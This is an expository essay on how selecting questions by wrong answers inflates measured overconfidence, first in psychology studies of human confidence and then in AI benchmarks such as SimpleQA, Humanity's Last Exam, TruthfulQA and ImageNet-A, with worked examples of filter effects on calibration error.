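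Better evidence comes from cases where difficulty and selection would have opposite effects on overconfidence. In 1987 David Ronis and Frank Yates compared people's answers to general-knowledge questions with their predictions of upcoming basketball games. People got fewer of the predictions right, so the hard-easy effect should have made them more overconfident about basketball, but they were more overconfident about general knowledge. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that nobody could have chosen the games for their surprising results.

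In 1988 Gideon Keren flashed letters on a screen. People identified 63.5% of them correctly at the shorter exposure and 77.2% at the longer one, and their overconfidence was close to zero at both. His results on an easy visual task, spotting the gap in a ring, fit the cue theory less well. People were clearly underconfident, and Gigerenzer and colleagues admit they can't explain this.

### A review of 130 samples

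By 1998 there were enough studies to compare random and selected sets more generally. Juslin and colleagues collected results from tests with two possible answers and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the researchers had said explicitly that they defined a population and drew from it at random. This gave them 35 representative samples and 95 selected ones, each from a different group of people:

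| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

The margin of error on each overconfidence score is about 2 points, so the average for representative questions is indistinguishable from zero. The last row shows that this average isn't the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Juslin and colleagues found no study with random questions and accuracy above 75% that showed statistically significant overconfidence.

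It takes only mild selection to lower accuracy from 72% to 64%. The odds of being right fall from 2.57 to 1.78, which corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1.4. A quiz writer would produce this drop by keeping every question that people get wrong and discarding three in ten of those they get right. Some individual experiments imply stronger selection:

| Comparison | Accuracy, random questions | Accuracy, selected questions | Implied selection ratio |
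|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment | 71.7% | 52.9% | 2.3 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, second experiment | 75.3% | 56.2% | 2.4 |
| Juslin's 1994 experiment | 76.2% | 62.8% | 1.9 |
| Juslin and colleagues, 130 samples | 72% | 64% | 1.4 |

These ratios show how much selection would be enough to explain the difference. They don't directly measure what question writers did, because the random and selected questions often covered different subjects. Juslin and colleagues put any study that didn't describe its sampling in the selected group, so some of the 95 selected samples were probably close to random, which may have lowered that group's average.

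The two groups had identical mean confidence, which is about what mild selection should produce. As in the previous section's example, a larger share of wrong answers lowers mean confidence a little. In the first German experiment, people were only about ten points more confident when right than when wrong. With a gap that small, the extra wrong answers in the selected samples would lower mean confidence by less than one point.

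To answer Griffin and Tversky, Juslin and colleagues compared the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% with the 29 selected samples that had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Both groups averaged 65% right, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the representative ones, so difficulty can't account for the whole difference.

Since accuracy was equal, mean confidence must have been about 75% on the selected questions and 70% on the representative ones. That fits the cue theory. People often lack good cues for a hard set of random questions, and they notice this. But the cues seem as good as usual if someone has picked questions on which they mislead.

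The comparison has weaknesses. Twelve samples are not many, and about half of all the representative samples came from the reviewers' laboratory in Uppsala, although results from those samples differed little from the others. The 5 points of overconfidence on hard questions drawn at random also need an explanation.

### How a hard-easy effect can appear without a bias

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it, and they describe three causes.

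One reason hard tests show overconfidence and easy tests show underconfidence is that the confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. Suppose people's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the number they report differs from it by 10 points, upward half the time and downward the other half. At 75%, these errors cancel out. When people are certain, they can't report more than 100%, so half of their reports are 100% and half are 90%. They are always right but their mean reported confidence is 95%, so they look underconfident. When they are guessing, they can't report less than 50%, so their reports average 55% and they look overconfident. Hard tests contain many guesses, while easy tests contain many answers people are certain of. Juslin and colleagues estimated the actual size of the reporting errors from almost 40,000 answers collected in their own laboratory. Errors of that size would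 add 6 points of overconfidence to a test with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence to one with 100% accuracy.

At 65% accuracy, the same estimate gives about 3 points of overconfidence, more than half of the 5 points on the hard random sets.

A second cause of the hard-easy effect, called linear dependency, is that accuracy is used twice, once to measure difficulty and once to calculate overconfidence. The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck that lowers measured accuracy raises the score by the same amount. Imagine four people who each know 75% of the answers in some subject and are 75% confident. On a short test, two of them get 80% by luck and two get 70%. The first two appear underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5. Plotted against accuracy, their scores show a hard-easy effect even though all four are perfectly calibrated. The remedy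 is to split the questions in two and measure difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that luck on the first half doesn't affect the score from the second.

The third cause is regression to the mean, which can occur even without measurement error. Suppose people get 60% of the questions right on one topic and 90% on another, but have only a rough idea of which topic they know better, so they are 70% confident on the first and 80% on the second. They look overconfident by 10 points on the hard topic and underconfident by 10 on the easy one. This hard-easy effect is real, since new questions would show the same pattern, but it is odd to call it a bias toward overconfidence when average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%.

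Juslin and colleagues corrected for the first two causes, using 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. The slopes below show how overconfidence changes with accuracy. A slope of −0.63 means overconfidence falls by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

| Correction | Slope | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Scale ends | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
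| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

With both corrections, the line predicts 3 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. Juslin and colleagues call the remaining effect modest. This line's slope isn't statistically different from zero, but its margin of error also includes −0.47, three-quarters of the original slope. The data are too limited to show that the effect has gone, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

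Their simpler comparison sorted all 130 samples by mean confidence instead of accuracy. Overconfidence then no longer rose or fell reliably with the sorting measure. Whether people were generally confident or doubtful, overconfidence was scattered around zero in the representative samples and stayed at a roughly constant, higher level in the selected ones. If people simply failed to notice how hard a test was, we would expect overconfidence in the representative samples too.

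### Overconfidence that remained

Other researchers still found overconfidence with random questions. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) argue that question selection can't explain overconfidence and that random sampling doesn't eliminate it. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) also found overconfidence on difficult questions after correcting their data for random error in people's reports. Harvey concluded in a review from the same year, *Confidence in judgment*, that some overconfidence remains after researchers fix the sampling problem. Juslin and colleagues reply that these studies used difficult questions, where regression and the ends of the scale produce overconfidence anyway. This is a fair objection to treating the studies as proof of a reasoning flaw, but people who face hard random questions are still often more confident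 than they should be.

The form of the question matters too. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to separate psychological effects from statistical ones. They introduced the method of splitting the questions in two. Using it, they found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics. But people were much more overconfident when they gave a range for an unknown number than when they chose between two answers. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

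Juslin and two other colleagues studied this difference in 1999 and attributed most of it to random error in people's judgments, which worsens calibration more when people have to give a range. They also found a modest bias because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. The near-zero average in the 2000 review applies only to questions with two possible answers, since Juslin and colleagues left all other formats out of it.

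Some direct evidence also points to a flaw in reasoning, though the early results were weak. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong. In one of their experiments this reduced overconfidence by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and a later replication found no effect.

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, had more success with a different method. They suspected that people settle on the answer that feels more familiar, look for an explanation of why it is true and barely consider the other one. To test this, they gave 184 students at Ohio State University 30 two-answer questions about personal finance. Some students judged the two answers together, as in most studies. Others gave the probability that each answer was true, judging it as though it were the only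 one offered. The researchers then rescaled the two numbers to add to 100%. If a student gave 80% to one answer and 40% to the other, confidence in the first became 80/120, or 67%.

Students who judged the answers separately were less overconfident. In a second experiment with 141 students, those who also had to explain in writing why each answer was true were even less overconfident, and on some questions they were underconfident. All the groups answered the same questions, so how the questions were selected can't explain the differences. People apparently neglect the answer they don't favor, which the cue theory doesn't predict.

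The overall level of overconfidence in this study is harder to interpret, because Sieck and colleagues chose the wrong answer options by how many people had picked them before. They took their questions from a multiple-choice quiz that 4,024 high school seniors had answered. One question asked which type of car insurance covers damage to your own car after an accident you caused. The right answer is collision insurance, but 35% of the seniors had chosen liability insurance, so liability became the more tempting wrong answer in the new test. Choosing wrong answers this way helps when comparing groups, but it also uses knowledge of the right answers to select what goes into the test.

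### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat accepts that random sampling can remove overconfidence, but he thinks it leaves little evidence about what happens to people's confidence when the popular answer is wrong. People know a good deal about the world around them, so a random sample consists mostly of questions that the majority gets right. When he drew pairs of European countries at random, people correctly answered 79.5% of the questions about population and 78.2% of those about area.

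He therefore built a test with 62 questions that most people got right and 62 that most got wrong, on general knowledge, geography, the lengths of lines, the areas of shapes and other people's preferences. The 120 students who took it were right 68.6% of the time on the first kind and 31.0% on the second. Their mean confidence was nearly the same on both, at 70.0% and 69.8%, so they could hardly tell which questions they were likely to get wrong.

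Koriat treats the close match between confidence and accuracy on questions most people got right as support for random sampling. That goes a little too far, because a random draw would also include some questions most people got wrong. Those questions give a clearer result. If a tester picks only them, people can be overconfident by almost 39 points without being any more confident than usual.

These questions also reverse the usual link between confidence and accuracy. On questions that most people got right, those who chose the right answer were more confident than those who chose the wrong one (71.7% vs. 64.9%). On questions that most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer were more confident (70.8% vs. 66.6%). Koriat found the same reversal in 16 earlier experiments, on tasks that included remembering sentences and guessing the meaning of foreign words.

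He argues that people bring several considerations to mind and are confident if most of them support the same answer. Since people share much of their knowledge, an answer that seems well supported to one person will seem so to most others. People are therefore more confident in popular answers. Popular answers are usually right in everyday life, so confidence is a good guide to accuracy there.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. It doesn't change under a constant selection ratio, but Koriat's results show that it can change a lot when a tester picks questions by what the majority answers. AUROC was 0.67 on a set of randomly drawn questions from an earlier study, 0.60 on questions that most people got right, and 0.43 (worse than chance) on questions that most got wrong. On the last two sets combined, it was 0.52. A selected test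 can therefore make people look unable to tell what they know, even if their confidence is a useful guide on ordinary questions.

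## What happens when questions are kept because models get them wrong?

Koriat deliberately collected questions that most people get wrong. Builders of AI benchmarks often do the same with models, because leading models get nearly everything right on older tests. The easiest way to find questions that models fail is to try each one on a few models first. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known benchmarks that report calibration, both filtered their questions this way.

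### SimpleQA: one wrong answer in four

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models. If all four were right, they had to drop the question and write another. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Later the team replaced one of these with the weaker GPT-3.5, which made the new questions slightly easier because a question could now be kept even if only GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

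Suppose the four attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability $q$. The question is dropped only if all four are right, which happens with probability $q^4$, so it is kept with probability $1-q^4$. A question that models get right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of being kept, and one that they get right half the time has a 94% chance.

The effect on calibration depends on whether the model's stated confidence differs between easier and harder questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 easier questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 500 harder ones. About 172 of the easier questions and 469 of the harder ones survive the filter, and the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. If its stated confidence is 90% on the easier questions and 50% on the harder ones, it still looks perfectly calibrated. If its stated confidence is 70% on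 every question, it was calibrated before the filter but looks overconfident by 9 points afterwards.

The bias can be much larger when a model always gets some questions right. In the previous example of repeated attempts, the model was 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions. It always got 700 right, always got 100 wrong and had an even chance on the other 200. SimpleQA's rule, which keeps a question if even one of four answers is wrong, would remove all 700 and keep about 288 of the other 300. On a fresh attempt the model would get about 94 of these right, or 33%, so a calibrated model would look overconfident by 47 percentage points.

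On the finished test, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and o1-preview 42.7%. As described earlier, o1-preview's stated confidence was too high, but how often it repeated an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. Both measures used the same questions, so the filter can't explain the difference between them. The filter may still have lowered both calibration curves. In that case, o1-preview's answer frequencies would have looked underconfident on unfiltered questions.

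Wei and colleagues also checked whether their test was hard only for OpenAI's models by running it on Anthropic's models, which had not been used to filter the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and declined to answer 35.0%. On the questions it attempted, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. They concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general.

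That is a reasonable conclusion about difficulty, but it doesn't show that the filter didn't affect calibration. Models from different companies share many of their errors, so a filter built on GPT-4 will also pick out questions that Claude gets wrong. Wei and colleagues describe calibration results for four OpenAI models, with no comparison on questions the filter rejected.

### Humanity's Last Exam: 70,000 attempts for 2,500 questions

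The filter for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was much stricter. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts contributed questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before an expert could submit a question, Phan and colleagues had several leading models try it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. If the question called for a short written answer, every model had to fail. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The table compares the two benchmarks' rules, again assuming independent attempts and an equal chance of success for each model:

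| Chance that each model is right | Kept by SimpleQA (at least one of four wrong) | Kept by HLE (all six wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | one in a million |
| 50% | 94% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 26% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 74% |

SimpleQA's rule mainly removes questions that models nearly always get right. HLE's rule also removes most questions that models get right only occasionally.

Contributors had good reason to keep trying. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer options.

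This makes sense for a test of knowledge, because a lucky guess shouldn't count as knowledge, but it is a problem for a test of calibration. Suppose a model guesses among five options and reports 20% confidence. It is calibrated only if one in five of these guesses is right. If contributors rework the questions it guessed right until it gets them wrong, the model looks overconfident even at 20%.

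Revising a question until models get it wrong would distort the results even if the revisions made it no harder. Suppose six models each have a 50% chance of answering any version of a question correctly, independently of one another. The chance that all six get a given version wrong is 1.6%, but a contributor who tries ten versions has a 15% chance of finding one that they all get wrong.

The models tried questions more than 70,000 times, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked and refined these, and the final public set has 2,500. The reviewers were meant to keep out questions that merely trick models, but under their instructions they could also accept questions below graduate level if the models got them wrong. They were also asked to tidy up mathematical notation where possible, which worked against the filter because, according to the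 instructions, models often succeed once someone has done so.

### Two explanations for errors above 70 points

Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the finished exam. Four of them had helped to filter the questions and four had not:

| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
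| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80 |

Phan and colleagues think models should recognise that such questions are beyond them and report low confidence. They take the high calibration errors as a sign that models hallucinate, or confidently make things up. Their view has some support because many of the questions are visibly obscure or technical, and a person without the right training would know they were guessing.

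The other explanation is that the filter produced much of the gap. Phan and colleagues say the low accuracy is partly by design, because they tried to remove questions that models could answer. They don't apply the same caution to calibration error, even though it depends on accuracy. If a filter removes every question a model answered correctly, the error reflects only how confident the model was, no matter how well calibrated it was on the full set of questions before filtering. The models used for filtering scored a little above zero mainly because they don't give the same answer every time and can guess right on multiple-choice questions.

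A model also couldn't easily predict from the look of a question that it would get it wrong. More than 80% of the attempts didn't pass the filter, mostly because at least one model answered correctly. Some may have been easy questions from contributors trying out the system, but many were presumably questions that an expert expected to be hard.

The pass rate also limits how much of the overconfidence the filter can explain. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1 was 93% confident on average on the published questions. Suppose o1 tried all 70,000 and failed on the 13,000 that passed. Its accuracy across all 70,000 was then at most 81%. If its average confidence across them was also at least 93%, it was overconfident by at least 12 points before any filtering. The minimum falls to about 7 points if we allow for multiple-choice questions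 that only o1 answered correctly, by luck.

On the published questions, o1's overconfidence score was 85 points. Its score on all the questions that contributors tried could be anywhere from around 10 points to close to 85, depending on how often o1 failed on questions that another model got right. So o1 was probably overconfident, as Phan and colleagues believe, but the exam is a poor measure of how much. Measuring that would require o1's results on the rejected questions.

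### Models that played no part in the filter

In January 2025, models that took no part in the filtering were only slightly better calibrated than those that did. Their average error was about 81 points, against 86 for the filtering models. Grok 2, one of these models that took no part, got 3.0% of the questions right with an error of 87, almost the same as GPT-4o. If poor calibration came only from each model's own failures in the filter, the models that took no part should have been much better calibrated.

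This rules out the simplest version of the filter explanation. It doesn't rule out a version in which models share their errors, because if four to six leading models get a question wrong, the next one probably will too. It is also consistent with the questions being very hard and all the models being overconfident about them.

Later models offer a better test because they are much stronger than the models used to filter the questions, and filtering with a weak model distorts a strong model's results less. Calibration error should therefore fall as models improve, even if they remain just as confident. If models are instead learning to recognise their limits, the error should fall because they become less confident.

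Han and colleagues measured both in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | RMS calibration error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

(By definition, RMS error can't be smaller than the overconfidence score for the same answers, yet here it is up to three points smaller. The two must come from slightly different calculations, but the difference is too small to matter.)

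From o1 to o3, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 50 points, about 38 from lower confidence and 12 from higher accuracy. Han and colleagues found that this was not a sign of o3 learning its limits. They replaced each model's confidence with a random number from 0 to 100, and o3's stated confidence did not score significantly better than the random numbers. Its accuracy was much the same whether its confidence was high or low. They note that lower confidence by itself reduces calibration error on a test where models get most questions wrong.

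They then gave the models GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems that all four nearly always solve. o1 was 96% right and 100% confident, with an error of 4 points. o3 was 97% right but only 84% confident, with an error of 24. So o3 was less confident than o1 on easy questions as well as hard ones. It looked far better calibrated than o1 on HLE but far worse on GSM8k.

Asking o3 to explain its confidence cut its error on GSM8k to 9 points. o3 didn't give the explanations, but its lowest confidence figures disappeared. The size of that change is a reason not to read much into a single figure for stated confidence.

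All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8k, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy. For o1, confidence fell by 7 points and accuracy by 88. Even a calibrated model's confidence couldn't have fallen as far as its accuracy, because the filter had removed many of the questions it would have answered correctly. But the filter doesn't easily explain why o1 was almost as confident on research-level questions as on school arithmetic.

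### What changed by 2026

Phan and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard for HLE. In December 2026 it showed both accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. Grouping these by accuracy gives the following averages. The last column shows the error that a model would have if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer:

| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
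|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6% | 80 | 94 |
| 10–20% | 13 | 15% | 64 | 85 |
| 20–30% | 7 | 24% | 54 | 76 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41% | 45 | 59 |

Accuracy rises by 35 points from the bottom group to the top group, and calibration error falls by the same amount. Most of that drop in error therefore seems to come from models getting more questions right. Adding a model's accuracy to its RMS error gives a rough estimate of its mean confidence. For the four models that Han and colleagues studied, this estimate was within about three points of the real figure. By this estimate, mean confidence is around 86% in both the bottom and top groups and slightly lower in between.

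Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had an accuracy of 4.6% and an error of 88. By May 2026, according to Phan and colleagues' published figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51. A model with that accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have had an error of 54, so the newer Gemini was much better at answering the questions but hardly any better at expressing doubt about its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was almost as accurate, at 44.3%, but its error was only 38.

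The filter explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because better answers would also reduce the error on a hard, unfiltered test. The pattern does show that a falling calibration error on HLE is weak evidence that models have become better judges of what they know.

Comparing models with the same accuracy is more informative. Two models on the December leaderboard each answered about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The difference must come from the confidence they reported. The first model is better calibrated on these questions, but it is less certain to be better calibrated on ordinary ones, as o3's results on GSM8k show.

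The filter could still account for much of a strong model's remaining calibration error. Suppose a new model correctly answers 46% of the questions that passed the filter and all of the questions that the filter removed. It would get about 7,000 of the 70,000 attempts wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If it always reported 97% confidence, it would be overconfident by 51 points on the published exam but by only 7 points on the full set of attempts. This is the best case for the model, since it surely wouldn't get every rejected question right. Still, a 51-point gap on HLE needn't imply a gap nearly that large elsewhere.

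If accuracy keeps rising, calibration error will keep falling even for models that always report 100% confidence. A model that did this and got 74% of the questions right would have an error of 26 points, less than a third of GPT-4o's in 2025.

In September 2026, the exam's makers replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, a version they regularly correct and extend. If they judged which questions were easy by whether current models got them right, they were again selecting on the answer, this time against much stronger models. Other test builders select for surprising failures even when the questions are simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose the starting questions in *Humanity's First Exam* partly for the "Shock Value" of seeing a leading model get them wrong.

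The makers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions, in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' guide to its methods, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and the firm scores a single attempt at each on accuracy alone. Its HLE-Diamond scores therefore can't show whether the newest models express less confidence when their answers are wrong. A model that was 80% accurate and always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of 20 points, equal to the lowest of any model on the December HLE leaderboard.

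### Calibration error and hallucination

Apart from the filter, there is another objection to how Phan and colleagues read their results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, disputes the link between calibration error and hallucination. It replies directly to HLE with the example, given in an earlier section, of a model that is always wrong but has no calibration error. The paper argues that the exam's calibration error measures how well models estimate their chances of being right after they have answered, not whether they make things up.

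A model that invents a date of birth and adds that it is 5% confident may be perfectly calibrated, but the user still has an invented date and may ignore the warning. For many uses, "I don't know" would be a better answer. HLE gives no credit for that answer, nor do eight of the nine other influential benchmarks in the paper's review, and the ninth gives only partial credit. A model that guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that says it doesn't know, which encourages developers to build models that guess.

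The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions. With a target of 90%, for example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then has a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty for SimpleQA and noted that none of the models they tested would have scored above zero with a 9-point penalty.

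This scoring method rewards models for declining to answer, but it doesn't remove the effect of a filter. Suppose a calibrated model answers only when it is 95% sure. On ordinary questions, it gains an average of half a point per answer. If a filter is 20 times as likely to keep a question the model gets wrong as one it gets right, only 49% of the model's answers on the filtered test are right, and it loses an average of about 4 points per answer. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would teach it to decline ordinary questions it could have answered reliably.

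## How much of the measured overconfidence comes from filters and wrong answer keys?

The studies that come closest to measuring a filter's effect on calibration mostly compare accuracy, and the older ones used models long out of date. They are still useful because, if a model's confidence stays the same, each percentage point of accuracy lost to a filter adds a point of overconfidence. Wrong answer keys add to measured overconfidence in the same way, and filtering makes them more common.

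### Filtered and unfiltered questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains both filtered and unfiltered questions. It tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't try on the model.

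Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be true. GPT-3 averaged 0.28 on the unfiltered questions. Its average of 0.21 on the whole benchmark implies an average of about 0.14 on the filtered ones, half as high. GPT-J, a similar model that played no part in the filtering, averaged 0.29 on the unfiltered questions and about 0.24 on the filtered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 19 combinations of model and prompt, the one used as the filter had the largest gap between the two sets of questions.

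Even changing the prompt nearly eliminated the gap between unfiltered and filtered questions. When the instructions encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful, it averaged 0.60 on the unfiltered questions and 0.58 on the filtered ones. The gap shrank partly because GPT-3 gave many more non-committal answers, which this benchmark counts as true.

The comparison probably understates the filter's effect, since Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions to mislead models too. The comparison can't be repeated now because the version of GPT-3 used for the filtering is no longer available. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), which set out to write new questions matching the old ones, had to leave out the filtered part for this reason.

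In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs in the same way. Their test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures of animals and everyday objects that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Automatic filters cut these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. Another classifier, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right, roughly 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

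The filter removed every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and any to which it gave the correct category a probability above 15%. The second rule discards mistakes where the classifier split its probability between the right category and a wrong one, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be more confident than its mistakes in general. This makes the set especially unsuitable for judging calibration.

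Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, measured calibration on ImageNet-A for classifiers that hadn't done the filtering. One had learned from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs that ResNet-50 learned from. The others had first learned from about a billion Instagram pictures:

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, ImageNet-A | RMS calibration error, ImageNet-A |
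|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% | 54.5 |
| Same design, Instagram first | 82.2% | 45.4% | 26.8 |
| Largest design, Instagram first | 85.4% | 61.0% | 17.6 |

The first two classifiers have the same design and differ by only 3 points on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A they differ by 35 points, and the second has half the calibration error. A likely reason is that the first classifier was trained on the same pictures as the filter model and developed the same weaknesses. The second classifier's billion extra training pictures probably also help with unusual photographs in general.

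Orhan didn't measure calibration on ordinary photographs, but a classifier that gets 79% of them right can't be overconfident by more than 21 points on average, even if it has 100% confidence in every answer. That limit is far below the error of 54.5 on the filtered set.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests. The procedure repeatedly trains simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the examples, then removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. One of the tests, MNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Before filtering, most models got 80% to 90% of it right. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%.

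Nearly every model dropped several places in the rankings when tested on examples it had filtered, and none rose. Phang and colleagues recommend never using the model that filtered a test to judge how hard that test is.

They found something similar where people wrote the examples. For a dataset called ANLI, writers tried to come up with sentence pairs that a particular model would get wrong. RoBERTa-Large, one of the targeted models, later scored well below chance on the examples written against it. A model choosing among three answers must give its top answer a probability of at least 33%, so if its accuracy is lower than that, it will look overconfident even if it rates all three answers about equally likely.

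### A lighter filter in 2025

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced Wei and colleagues' 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and evened out the mix of topics and answer types. They also corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, and started accepting numerical answers that were close enough.

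Cleaning the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. This score is almost the same as its accuracy because the model attempted nearly every question. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave future models room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6. That is close to the original score of 55.1, so comparing only the original and final scores would hide both changes.

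The filter used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also helped decide which near-duplicates to keep. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original test. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. These were the only statistically significant falls among 13 models. The Gemini 2.5 models, relatives of Gemini 2.0 Flash, were an exception to this pattern, with changes of less than 1.5 points. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, report accuracy but not calibration.

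The results can be put on a common scale by calculating the selection ratio that would produce each fall in accuracy. The last column shows how often a calibrated answerer would be right at 80% confidence if that ratio applied there:

| Test | Model tested | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with it | Implied selection ratio | Right at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, last step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 56% | 1.1 | 78% |
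| TruthfulQA | GPT-J | 29% | 24% | 1.3 | 76% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3 (the filter model) | 28% | 14% | 2.4 | 63% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101, Instagram first | 82% | 45% | 5.6 | 42% |
| MNLI, strongest filter | RoBERTa-Large | 90% | 45% at most | at least 10 | 28% at most |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79% | 10% | 34 | 11% |

The ratios are rough, partly because the ordinary photographs cover 1,000 categories while ImageNet-A covers only 200, and because the TruthfulQA rows compare different questions. The ratios also include any drop in accuracy caused by visibly harder questions, so the last column may overstate the effect on calibration.

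### Why filters collect wrong answer keys

Suppose 1,000 questions include 30 with wrong answer keys, and a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. On the 970 questions with correct keys, it gets 776 right and 194 wrong. Its answers to the other 30 are marked wrong unless it happens to make the same mistake as the key. If it never does, a tester who keeps only the failures is left with 224 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%.

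The model answered about 24 of those 30 questions correctly. If it was also confident in those answers, the test counts them as overconfident.

In general, if a share $w$ of the original keys is wrong and the filter model's true error rate is $e$, then:

$$\text{share of wrong keys after filtering} = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)\,e}$$

The problem gets worse as the filter model gets better, because it makes fewer real mistakes to dilute the bad keys. With 30 wrong keys in 1,000:

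| Filter model's true error rate | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 515 | 6% |
| 20% | 224 | 13% |
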